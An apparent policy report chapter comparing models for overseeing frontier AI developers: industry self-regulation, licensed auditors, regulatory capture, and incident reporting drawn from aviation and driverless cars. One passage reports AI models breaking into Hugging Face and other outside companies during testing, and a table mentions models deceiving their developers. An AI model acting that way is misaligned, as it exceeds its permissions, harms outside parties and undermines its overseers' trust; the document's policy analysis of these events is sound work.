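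Brokers have sometimes had too much influence over their own supervisor. In *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (1994), William Christie and Paul Schultz examined published prices for 100 heavily traded shares on Nasdaq. The brokers' association that supervised the dealers also owned the market at the time. Prices moved in eighths of a dollar, but dealers almost never used the odd eighths for 70 of the shares. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at customers' expense. In 1996 the SEC censured the association for failing to police the dealers, and the association gave the public more seats on its boards.

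FINRA and its predecessor also examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without uncovering his fraud, which collapsed in 2008. The SEC missed it too, despite detailed warnings, so a purely public regulator might have done no better. The failure to stop Allen Stanford, who sold fraudulent bank certificates, was more specific to FINRA. FINRA's own review in 2009 found that staff had received several warnings about him between 2003 and 2005 but had doubted whether they had authority over the certificates.

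FINRA's powers also face a constitutional challenge, because American courts limit how much government power Congress can give a private group. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage before the SEC had reviewed the decision. In 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. A private AI body that tried to shut a developer out of the market would face the same objection. A public agency would probably have to confirm its harshest penalties before they took effect, and that delay would be more serious with a dangerous model than with a dishonest broker.

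### The proposals of Hassabis and the Treasury

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an AI body of this type on 14 July 2026. He wrote in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that it could be a public-private partnership or a self-regulatory organisation under federal oversight. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, and industry would provide most of its funding.

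At first, developers would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before being offered in the United States. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological threats, deception and attempts to get around safeguards. The body would revise the tests perhaps every three months and eventually write its own secret tests.

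A model would count as "frontier-class" if it scored highly enough on a set of benchmarks. Unlike the computing-power thresholds in state laws and the EU's AI Act, benchmarks would catch a capable model trained with little computing power. But they would catch it only after somebody had built and tested it, and a developer that wanted to avoid review might submit a weakened version. Hassabis would exempt all models below the frontier, wherever they came from, and cover frontier-class models, including open-weight and Chinese ones. If the danger grew, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

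Hassabis wanted the body running within months, ideally "before year-end", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Rivals including Sam Altman and Elon Musk approved of the proposal, though Axios noted that Amodei's plan would let a federal agency block releases from the first day.

Three days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan, and that the White House chief of staff was reviewing it. The article, which Claims Journal carried, described an independent body that would answer to the SEC. Banks wanted protection from AI-assisted hacking, while developers wanted something more predictable than the government's sudden interventions that summer. The article left open what the body would test, who would pay for it and what the SEC would do. The SEC knows brokers well but knows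 very little about AI models, so it could judge the fairness of the body's procedures more easily than the quality of its tests.

The administration then circulated a draft executive order to create the organisation. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*, the order had stalled by late summer and lacked enough support inside the administration. The industry did not agree on the idea either. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against a standards body (Gold 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). On 14 September Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

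By the end of the month, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which were already working together on Hassabis's idea, had decided to go on without the government. They hoped to open a "Standards Authority for Frontier AI" by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The authority would set standards for pre-release tests and incident reports, and certify outside auditors, but nobody had explained how it would enforce the standards, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The companies had not announced its opening by early December.

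The new plan is modeled on FINRA in name but lacks most of what makes FINRA work. No law would require developers to join, no agency would approve the rules, and a company that disliked a decision could leave. Thomas points out that FINRA can coordinate rival brokers without breaching antitrust law because Congress wrote the arrangement into statute. The three firms would have no such protection if their private body coordinated a slowdown, as Hassabis suggested his federal body might.

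### Who would control a single AI body

Thomas wants Congress to create a new supervising agency and require every large developer to join one self-regulatory organisation. The agency would recognise the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' existing trade group, as that organisation. Each member would have a seat on its board, alongside independent directors whom the agency approved. The organisation could set minimum testing periods, require companies to spend a share of revenue on safety, and suspend a model whose developer had skipped a test. If the organisation failed to act, the agency could go to court itself.

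Such rules could change faster than a statute. If the organisation found that models had learned to recognise one of its tests for biological weapons, it could replace the test that day, and the agency could still reverse the decision later. FINRA already makes minor rule changes this way. A common minimum testing period would also stop Alder or Birch from reaching the market first by cutting its testing short.

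But an AI body would have perhaps a dozen members. Thomas thinks this would make them easier to watch, and admits that each would have far more influence than a brokerage has. If all members paid equal fees, expelling one would cost the AI body a twelfth of its income and FINRA about a three-thousandth. The AI body would therefore have a strong reason to settle for a warning instead.

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, set out five problems that any such body would have to solve:

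1. Companies would be funding their own evaluators.
2. Tests would produce national security secrets, and access to every developer's unreleased models would make the body a target for spies.
3. Allied governments and the public might not trust an American body that industry paid for.
4. Developers could refuse access to their models, and would compete with the body for staff.
5. Scientists have no settled way to measure how dangerous a model is.

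Nguyen and colleagues would address the funding problem by splitting the work. Money from outside the industry would pay for deciding what counts as safe, companies would pay for shared testing equipment, and institutions with a record of public service would carry out the evaluations. Companies would have to promise money and access together for several years, so that they couldn't quietly withdraw either. This plan is more independent than Thomas's, in which company staff would help write the audit rules, but somebody would have to find the outside money every year. Nguyen and colleagues also want the body to certify how a company tests and monitors its models, because certifying one version gives little assurance about the next.

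In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, the law professor Stavros Gadinis (2026) argues that oversight of AI needs independence from the president as well as from companies. He writes that since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026, the president controls every federal agency except the Federal Reserve. He says the Treasury's version would have reported to a Treasury official, whereas Bloomberg had named the SEC as the supervisor. In either case the president could dismiss the supervisor, so a company in political favour might escape a finding that would stop its rival.

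Gadinis prefers international accounting standards as a model. Accountants' professional bodies began writing them in 1973. The SEC refused to recognise the standards until the group writing them changed, and in 2001 the group became a board of full-time members who had given up their ties to firms. Since 2009 public regulators have been able to veto appointments to the board but not its decisions. More than 140 jurisdictions now require its standards. However, the SEC's refusal produced the reform, so this model also needed a public authority whose recognition the group wanted. And it leaves the checking to auditors, who are usually chosen and paid by the companies they check.

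### Licensed auditors that compete for clients

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a market for such checks in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set a required result, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and license private regulators able to achieve it. Every AI company covered would have to hire one but could switch to another. The private regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, perhaps using AI to monitor AI. In principle this would reduce regulatory lag, because a private regulator with a better test could use it without waiting for a legislature.

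In April 2025 the policy analyst Dean Ball adapted the idea into a voluntary scheme. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that a government commission license private bodies, which would publish safety standards and audit developers once a year. A certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm that other people caused by misusing its models. It would lose this protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It would remain liable for its own use of a model, so people harmed by a model that escaped during testing could still sue.

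Ball argues that judges and juries should not write the first standards for AI through scattered lawsuits, and that nobody expects a telephone company to pay for frauds committed by phone. Lawsuits are also expensive, with about half of what defendants pay in American injury cases going to lawyers and other costs. But a safe harbour removes one of the few protections against dangers that no regulator foresaw. Its effect would depend on how the law defines misuse. OpenAI answered the lawsuit over Adam Raine's death partly by saying that he had broken its terms of use, and under a loosely written law that argument might become a complete defence. Ball suggests that lawmakers could limit the protection to smaller harms, such as property damage below $500 million.

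The main safeguard against lax auditors is that if the commission revoked an auditor's licence, every developer the auditor had certified would lose its protection at once, including those that had done nothing wrong. This would give developers a reason to avoid an auditor with careless clients. Thomas objects that the threat is weaker when an auditor has only a few clients, and that a voluntary scheme cannot stop a race because the most reckless company can decline to join.

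Illinois will be the first state to test compulsory audits. Its SB 315 requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The start date gives an audit profession time to form. But yearly audits suit AI models poorly, because a developer releasing at OpenAI's pace in the autumn of 2026 would make about six major releases between audits. Auditors can check how the company decides that a model is ready instead of checking each model, but the company could follow a sound procedure and still make a bad decision.

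*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that there is not yet an independent market for AI audits, so the government should do the audits first and gradually hand them over to private auditors. Even then, it says, the government should approve each auditor and keep the power to step in, and passing an audit should not protect a company from lawsuits. This would be safer for users than Ball's plan, but it removes the legal protection that was supposed to persuade developers to join.

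### Why a paid auditor may be lenient

Suppose Alder must have its new chatbot audited and can choose between two licensed firms, one strict and one lenient, each charging $1 million. There is a 40% chance that the chatbot has a serious fault. If it does, the strict auditor has a 90% chance of finding the fault and the lenient one has a 30% chance. Fixing it would cost Alder $10 million in work and lost sales. A fault that nobody finds would do $50 million of harm to users, which Alder would not have to pay for.

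| Expected cost, in millions of dollars | Strict auditor | Lenient auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Audit fee | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Fixing a fault that the auditor finds | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Alder's total | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| Harm to users from a missed fault | 2.0 | 14.0 |

Alder saves $2.4 million by choosing the lenient auditor, and its users lose $12 million. The strict auditor could not win the contract even if it worked for free, because Alder would still expect to pay $3.6 million for repairs. Competition between auditors gives Alder what it wants, a certificate with as little trouble as possible.

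Nguyen and colleagues point out that credit-rating agencies had much the same incentive before the 2008 financial crisis, because the sellers of bonds paid for the ratings. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006, according to the official American inquiry into the crisis. The collapse in house prices would have caused many downgrades even with honest ratings. But the agencies knew that sellers could take their business to a competitor.

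Assigning auditors at random removes their reason to please the client, and paying them from pooled fees stops the client from punishing an honest auditor by withholding payment. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested both measures in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally each plant hired its own pollution auditor. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the auditors' measurements. Later they also paid the auditors for accuracy.

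Under the usual system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so they could not say how much each contributed. An AI auditor would also have a harder job, because a judgement about whether a model is deceptive cannot be repeated exactly the way a pollution reading can. The study is still the best evidence that how auditors are paid changes what they report.

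The threat of losing its licence deters an auditor only if the auditor has much to lose. Suppose each client earns an auditor the same profit, and the auditor must overlook a fault to keep one of them. With ten clients, honesty would be more profitable if the chance of losing the licence exceeded 10%. With two clients the chance would have to exceed 50%, and with one client even certain loss of the licence would not make honesty more profitable. There are only about five frontier developers, so if several auditors competed, each would have one or two frontier clients, and assigning auditors to developers at random would suit this market better.

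Companies rarely welcome having their private overseers assigned to them. In 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for a board that would assign rating agencies to certain new securities. The final law replaced the requirement with a study, and the SEC never set up such a board. Among the AI proposals of 2026, Anthropic's framework includes random assignment as an option, but the House bills do not.

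### Regulatory capture and lobbying

A rule that a large company likes can also benefit the public, as when an honest restaurant supports hygiene inspections, so people who call any such rule "regulatory capture", as many often do, are using the term too broadly. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss count it as capture only if the industry's own efforts turned regulation away from the public interest. To show capture, a critic must say what the public interest required, show that the rule departed from it, and show that the industry caused the departure. Evidence of lobbying helps to show that the industry caused it, but isn't enough by itself.

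AI companies lobby the government. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before, and Anthropic reported $720,000, up from $280,000. Meta reported more than $24 million, though much of that concerned its older businesses. Larger sums go into elections. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light national rules. Its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million, equal to about four hours of its revenue that year, to a group that supports candidates who favour stronger safeguards.

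What companies ask for in private can differ from what they say in public. In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman told the Senate that an agency should license powerful models. The next month TIME published a document in which OpenAI had urged EU officials not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk under the AI Act. The final Act did not treat them as high-risk. OpenAI influenced the Act, or at least tried to, but treating every use of a general model as high-risk might have been a bad rule anyway.

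Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials discuss, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. The interviews show how experts expect capture to happen but don't measure how often it does. Agenda-setting would be hard to detect in a body run by developers because nobody would have to weaken a rule. The body could, for example, test models strictly on biological weapons and never test them for flattery.

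Critics also accuse the leading companies of wanting rules that burden their rivals. Aidan Gomez of Cohere called them a "cartel", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The accusation has some merit because fixed compliance costs take a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If following the rules cost $20 million a year, that would be less than 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue but 10% of the revenue of a rival with $200 million in sales.

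Thomas replies that training a frontier model already costs billions of dollars, so the expense of following safety rules would keep nobody out. That answers the objection for companies at the frontier, and Hassabis would exempt everyone else, but it doesn't answer it for open-weight models. Anyone can remove the safeguards from these models, so a requirement for lasting safeguards could bar them from the American market. The same requirement could cost OpenAI and Anthropic very little, because they sell access to models on their own servers. Whether that would be capture depends on whether open-weight models are dangerous, and the closed developers should not decide that.

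The largest AI companies do not always support strict rules. California's SB 1047 applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, which would have spared almost every small firm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and only Anthropic, after amendments, said that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Large developers seem to object less to rules they help write. A supervised industry body would let them do so, and its independent directors and public regulator would therefore need to know enough to disagree with them.

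### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when a regulator loses that knowledge. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every airliner design, but it has long allowed manufacturers' employees to make many of the checks on its behalf. Boeing has had a unit for this work since 2009, and by the time of the MAX the unit had about 1,500 people. Boeing paid and managed them, and an FAA office of about 45 people supervised them.

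Competition from its European rival Airbus gave Boeing a reason to hurry. Airbus announced a more efficient version of its A320 in December 2010 and sold it quickly. When American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, prepared to buy hundreds, Boeing gave up the idea of an entirely new aircraft and updated the 737, a design from the 1960s. The larger engines on the updated plane, the 737 MAX, changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically, based on a reading from a single sensor.

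At first the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans for the aircraft to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. Boeing meanwhile made MCAS much more powerful, and the FAA engineers responsible for judging it did not fully understand the change. Boeing also persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. It had promised airlines that pilots of older 737s would not need simulator training, and had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if its pilots did.

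On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. The plane crashed, killing 189 people. FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The agency reminded pilots how to respond but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in a similar way, killing 157 people. Other countries grounded the MAX before the FAA did.

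Investigators for a House of Representatives committee reported in September 2020 that both Boeing and the FAA had failed. In a simulator test in 2012, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to react to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. At least four of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this, and the investigators found no evidence that any of them told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised employees who answered said they had felt undue pressure. FAA managers also overruled their own engineers on other safety questions after Boeing objected.

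Congress changed the system that December. The FAA must now approve each person who acts for it inside a large manufacturer and assign that person an FAA adviser. Managers who interfere with these employees face penalties, and manufacturers must fully disclose systems like MCAS. The MAX returned to service after being grounded for 20 months. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight because workers had left out four bolts. A month later, a group of experts that Congress had asked for reported that, despite Boeing's reforms, employees who acted for the FAA could still face retaliation.

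Supervision of the MAX failed because Boeing controlled the careers of the people doing the checks and told the FAA too little, and the FAA office overseeing it was too small to find out for itself. Delegation itself did not make the plane unsafe, since the FAA had delegated work during decades in which American flying became extraordinarily safe, helped by a strong system for reporting incidents. AI evaluators on a developer's premises would be better placed than Boeing's checkers if they worked for somebody else, but a regulator that had never tested a model could still miss what they left out of their reports.

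The FAA's acting head told Congress in 2019 that ending delegation would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Supervising five frontier AI developers would require far fewer people. An AI regulator could afford to repeat the most important tests itself and delegate mainly the work that requires staff it could not pay as much as the developers do.

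## Sharing reports of accidents and failures

A developer usually learns of a fault first, because it sees every complaint and failed test, while an outside evaluator sees only part of its work. If the developer tells nobody, its rivals may repeat the mistake and regulators may write rules for the wrong dangers.

As the Frontier Model Forum wrote in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), companies become reluctant to share what they know if they fear penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive position. Competition makes the last fear worse because customers can leave a firm that admits to a fault, whereas most would stay with a monopolist. They may go to a rival that has used the warning to repair its own product without having to find the fault itself.

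Suppose a firm called Alder finds that its chatbot gives wrong medicine doses for small children, and fixes the fault before anyone is hurt. Another firm, Birch, has a chatbot with the same fault. Reporting the fault would cost Alder $10 million in lost sales and a fine. If Alder keeps quiet, there is a 20% chance that the fault will become public and cost it $20 million, an expected cost of $4 million. Under a safe harbour, the regulator waives the fine for a prompt report and warns Birch without naming Alder, so reporting costs Alder only $1 million in staff time.

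| Expected cost, in millions of dollars | Alder reports the fault | Alder hides the fault |
|---|---|---|
| To Alder, without a safe harbour | 10 | 4 |
| To Alder, with a safe harbour | 1 | 4 |
| To Birch's users | 0 | 15 |

Without the safe harbour, Alder hides the fault and Birch's users suffer $15 million of harm. For penalties alone to change Alder's decision, being caught would have to cost it more than $50 million. With the safe harbour, a cost above $5 million would be enough. The safe harbour still needs penalties, because a firm that risked nothing by hiding a fault would not spend even $1 million on reporting it.

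*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes safe harbours that reduce penalties for companies that look for violations systematically, disclose them promptly and correct them. These safe harbours exclude some serious or bad-faith cases.

Much of the value of sharing reports comes from near misses, events that could have hurt someone but did not. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. A company can learn from near misses before anyone has a reason to sue, but near misses are also the easiest failures to hide.

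### How American aviation persuaded pilots to report mistakes

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low the air traffic controller's clearance allowed them to fly. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

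The FAA started a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975. It soon decided that people would report more freely to somebody who could not punish them, and that August it agreed to have the space agency NASA collect the reports. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out how the system works:

1. A pilot, mechanic, air traffic controller or anyone else sends NASA a description of what went wrong.
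2. NASA checks whether the report concerns a crime or an accident. If it does, NASA passes it to the authorities with the names included.
3. For all other reports, NASA returns the strip that identifies the sender, keeps no copy, and deletes details that could reveal who was involved.
4. NASA sends urgent warnings to the FAA and others at once, and publishes its wider findings periodically.

The sender keeps the strip as proof that they reported. If the FAA learns of the violation from another source, it can still investigate and record it, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the person's licence if four conditions hold. The violation must have been inadvertent. It must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must not have found the person in violation during the previous five years, and the person must have sent the report within ten days of the violation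 or of becoming aware of it.

NASA's confidential system for reporting aviation safety problems has received more than two million reports, according to Wei and Heim. NASA runs a system of the same design for the Federal Railroad Administration, but only 23 of about 800 American railway companies joined, and some left because they thought it ineffective. Having a neutral body collect reports evidently does not guarantee that an industry will take part.

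### The Commercial Aviation Safety Team

Reports prevent accidents only if someone acts on them. In 1997 two national commissions recommended cutting the aviation accident rate by 80% within ten years, according to the GAO, Congress's auditing agency. That year the FAA and the industry formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), which studies accidents and shared flight data, identifies the most dangerous patterns and develops remedies. Airlines adopt the remedies voluntarily, but FAA inspectors check that each airline has considered the risks and can watch it more closely if it hasn't.

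One such remedy concerned the alarms that warn pilots when they are flying too close to the ground. Pilots reported that the alarms sometimes sounded when the aircraft was safe, and some had begun to discount them. Analysts combined data from many airlines, which gave them more than any single airline would have had, and found what was setting them off. CAST's changes then made false alarms less frequent.

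The risk of death on American commercial flights fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, according to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018). The agency credits CAST "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities", so CAST cannot account for the whole fall. Werfelman (2024) reports research showing that the risk of dying on a scheduled flight has roughly halved every decade for five decades. If American flights had followed that trend, the risk would have fallen by 50%, which leaves 33 percentage points to attribute to CAST, other American improvements and chance.

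The split is rough, partly because the long trend includes some of CAST's own benefits. Fatal crashes are also so rare that the result depends on which years are counted. In February 2009, soon after the period ended, a regional airliner crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing 50 people. CAST probably saved lives, but nobody can say precisely how many.

Even with a mature reporting system, a regulator can fail to act on the data. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Federal investigators then counted 15,214 occasions in just over three years when helicopters and airliners there had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other. The FAA had the data but had left the helicopter route in place.

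### What Cruise left out of its report

Companies that run driverless cars must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran over her and stopped. Its sensors did not detect her underneath, so it pulled towards the side of the road and dragged her more than 20 feet.

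According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise employees did not mention the dragging in a video call with NHTSA the morning after the crash. They tried to show a video of it, but the part with the dragging did not play. Cruise's written report that afternoon also left out the dragging. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video the same day, but it did not correct the written account then or in its follow-up report ten days after the crash.

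About a year later, NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million for incomplete reports, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report*. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to a criminal charge of filing a false record and agreed to pay another $500,000. Prosecutors deferred the case for three years on condition that Cruise improve its compliance, and credited the company for cooperating and removing the employees responsible.

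Those fines were tiny for a business on which General Motors had spent more than $10 billion. Within weeks of the crash, California suspended Cruise's licence to run driverless cars, which hurt the company more than the fines did. The company's leaders left and it laid off about a quarter of its staff, as Fortune (2024) reported. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

Concealment was only one cause of these losses. California also judged the cars unsafe, and the business was expensive to run. But the case suggests that a regulator's power to stop a product deters a large company far more than a fine of one or two million dollars. It also shows that a legal duty to report within a day does not guarantee a complete report. NHTSA could check Cruise's account against a video, but the developer of a chatbot or an AI agent often holds the only full record of what happened.

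### What AI developers must report

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, the disclosure laws for frontier developers, both require reports of "critical safety incidents" and define the term the same way. The EU's reporting duties cover a wider range of harms.

| | California | New York, from January 2027 | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| What developers must report | Death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model, or after loss of control; catastrophic harm; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | The same | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights |
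| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The AI Office for frontier models; national authorities for high-risk systems |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| What the public sees | An anonymised yearly summary | Annual reports from the office | No regular publication required |

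In California, the 24-hour warning goes to whichever authority can deal with the danger, such as the police. The full reports are exempt from public records requests, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, and the first yearly summary is due on 1 January 2027. Legislators may receive the reports, though their copies may have trade secrets removed, according to CalMatters (2025). New York's 72-hour limit is one of the main differences from California's law that remained after amendments in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). New York also plans annual public reports, according to *What rules has New York placed on AI* (2025). Members of the public can also report incidents in both states.

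Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the EU's reporting deadlines depend on the harm. A company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten to report a death and 15 in other cases. These limits come from the AI Act's article on high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed most of its rules for those systems. For frontier models, the Act requires reports "without undue delay", and the code of practice sets similar limits, with five days to report a serious breach of the model's own security.

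A short reporting deadline gets a warning out quickly, but the company may not yet know what went wrong. Wei and Heim therefore suggest a brief first report that the company can amend later, as California allows.

The definitions matter more than the deadlines, because a deadline applies only to incidents that the law covers. Wei and Heim describe how American states once exempted breaches of encrypted data from their notification laws. Companies then failed to report breaches in which thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

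The American definition leaves out most harm to individual users. If a teenager dies after months of conversation with a chatbot, the EU's wording could cover the death, because it includes deaths that an AI system causes indirectly. The two American laws probably would not, since nobody stole the model or lost control of it. All three mostly leave out near misses. The deception clause is an exception, but it applies only if the model's behaviour shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and it excludes behaviour in evaluations designed to provoke it.

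### Who learned of the break-ins during tests

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face "in the middle of safety testing", as Axios put it. Anthropic's agents also hacked outside companies that year. These cases resembled the incidents that an aviation reporting system is meant to collect, because they revealed a danger that any developer running similar tests might face.

The news spread unevenly. The earlier warnings from two OpenAI employees had stayed inside the company. A European legislator complained that the EU heard of the attack from a blog post, and the FTC did not demand documents until three months later. Little is publicly known about what rival developers learned privately, or when. An early warning might have led them to check their own test environments, but it would not have helped a company that had made a different mistake.

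California's law probably did not require a report of the Hugging Face attack. The attack is not known to have killed or injured anyone, and the damage was far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe. A law could cover such cases by requiring a report whenever a model enters an outside system without permission, even if no one is harmed.

### What developers tell one another

The main private channel is an agreement that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum signed in March 2025. Under it, they share information about flaws in their models' safeguards, attempts to steal or manipulate models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as the ability to help with biological weapons or hacking. A company that receives a warning may use it only for safety and security, for example to test whether the same jailbreak works on its own model. This restriction also helps keep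 the exchange within antitrust law.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, published in February 2026, states that members have shared collections of jailbreaks and information about security flaws, and that this has helped improve their models. It does not give the number of reports or an example of a specific fix. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaign group that grades AI companies on safety, had already found the details of the agreement's use unclear. The channel may work well, but the only evidence available to outsiders is the members' own account.

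The Frontier Model Forum's system differs from NASA's in three ways that matter to users. Companies decide what to share, whereas a pilot can write to NASA without an employer's permission. The forum's narrow scope leaves out ordinary injuries, such as those from wrong medical advice. The forum also does not regularly publish findings from the reports. It takes no part in mandatory incident reporting, and warns that companies will share less if taking part in its system can trigger a legal duty to report. The concern is reasonable, but the forum's members would also benefit if such duties were narrow.

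*AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends a dedicated organisation for sharing reports of accidents and failures, with legal protection for companies that take part in good faith. The organisation could also accept reports from employees, as NASA does from airline pilots. Anonymity would be harder to protect than in aviation, because there are only about five frontier developers, compared with many thousands of pilots, and a detailed account of a break-in would identify the company at once. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) suggests replacing narrative reports with categories broad enough for several cases to fall into each. With so few developers, categories that broad could leave out the details a rival needs to fix the same fault.

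### Why a rising count can be good news

Without a complete official record, researchers count incidents mainly from news reports. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives two counts. The AI Incident Database, whose editors review cases by hand, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024 and fewer than 100 a year until 2022. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, automatically searches news in many languages. Its monthly count peaked at 435 in January 2026, when the six-month average was 326.

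These figures do not show that AI became 55% more dangerous in 2025, because more people used it and the same failure rate would have produced more incidents. ChatGPT's weekly users rose by 60% between April and October alone. Journalists may also have become quicker to notice AI's part in a fraud or an accident. The AI Incident Database over-represents English-language and prominent cases, and neither count includes failures that never reach the news.

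In a survey in the same Stanford report, by contrast, the share of organisations reporting an AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. But among those that reported any, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. These figures also depend on what people notice and admit.

If a safe harbour worked, the number of reports would rise because companies would disclose near misses they now hide. American aviation collected two million confidential reports during decades in which flying became much safer. A regulator would need to count serious injuries separately from near misses, and compare both with how much people use each product, to tell whether a rise came from better reporting or greater danger.

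### Immunity and the people who are hurt

The main objection to a safe harbour is that a company could escape responsibility by confessing. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines told the FAA, through a voluntary disclosure programme, that it had missed required inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft. An FAA supervisor let the planes keep flying, and they made 1,451 more flights before Southwest inspected them. After two FAA inspectors exposed the arrangement, the agency proposed a $10.2 million fine, and Southwest eventually paid $7.5 million. A safe harbour for AI would therefore have to end if the company kept a dangerous product on sale or kept reporting the same fault without fixing it.

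The usual answer is to protect the report but not the conduct it describes. If Alder's chatbot injured a child, the family could not use Alder's confidential report in court, but they could sue over the injury and demand the chat records and test results. A 2005 federal law sets a similar rule for American hospitals, keeping certain safety reports out of most lawsuits but leaving the patient's medical records available. NASA's system offers even narrower protection, because it limits what the FAA may do to the person who reports and does not stop an injured passenger from suing.

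This answer works less well when the injury is hard to recognise. A patient usually knows which hospital to ask for records, but Alder's users may not know that the dose was wrong or that the chatbot caused their child's illness. The confidential report might be the only document that connects the chatbot's error to the illness. A law could require Alder to notify affected users as a condition of the safe harbour. That would make reporting more expensive, so Alder might hide more faults, but without notification Alder's immunity would leave the families to bear the harm.

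Wei and Heim conclude that one reporting system can rarely serve both learning and punishment, because people withhold information from anyone who may fine them. European aviation combines a compulsory reporting channel for serious events with a voluntary one, removes names from the reports and protects people who make honest mistakes. AI could use a similar two-part system. Developers would have to tell a regulator about deaths, injuries and break-ins, and could face penalties for the conduct that caused them. Reports of near misses would go to a body that has no power to punish and would send warnings to every developer.
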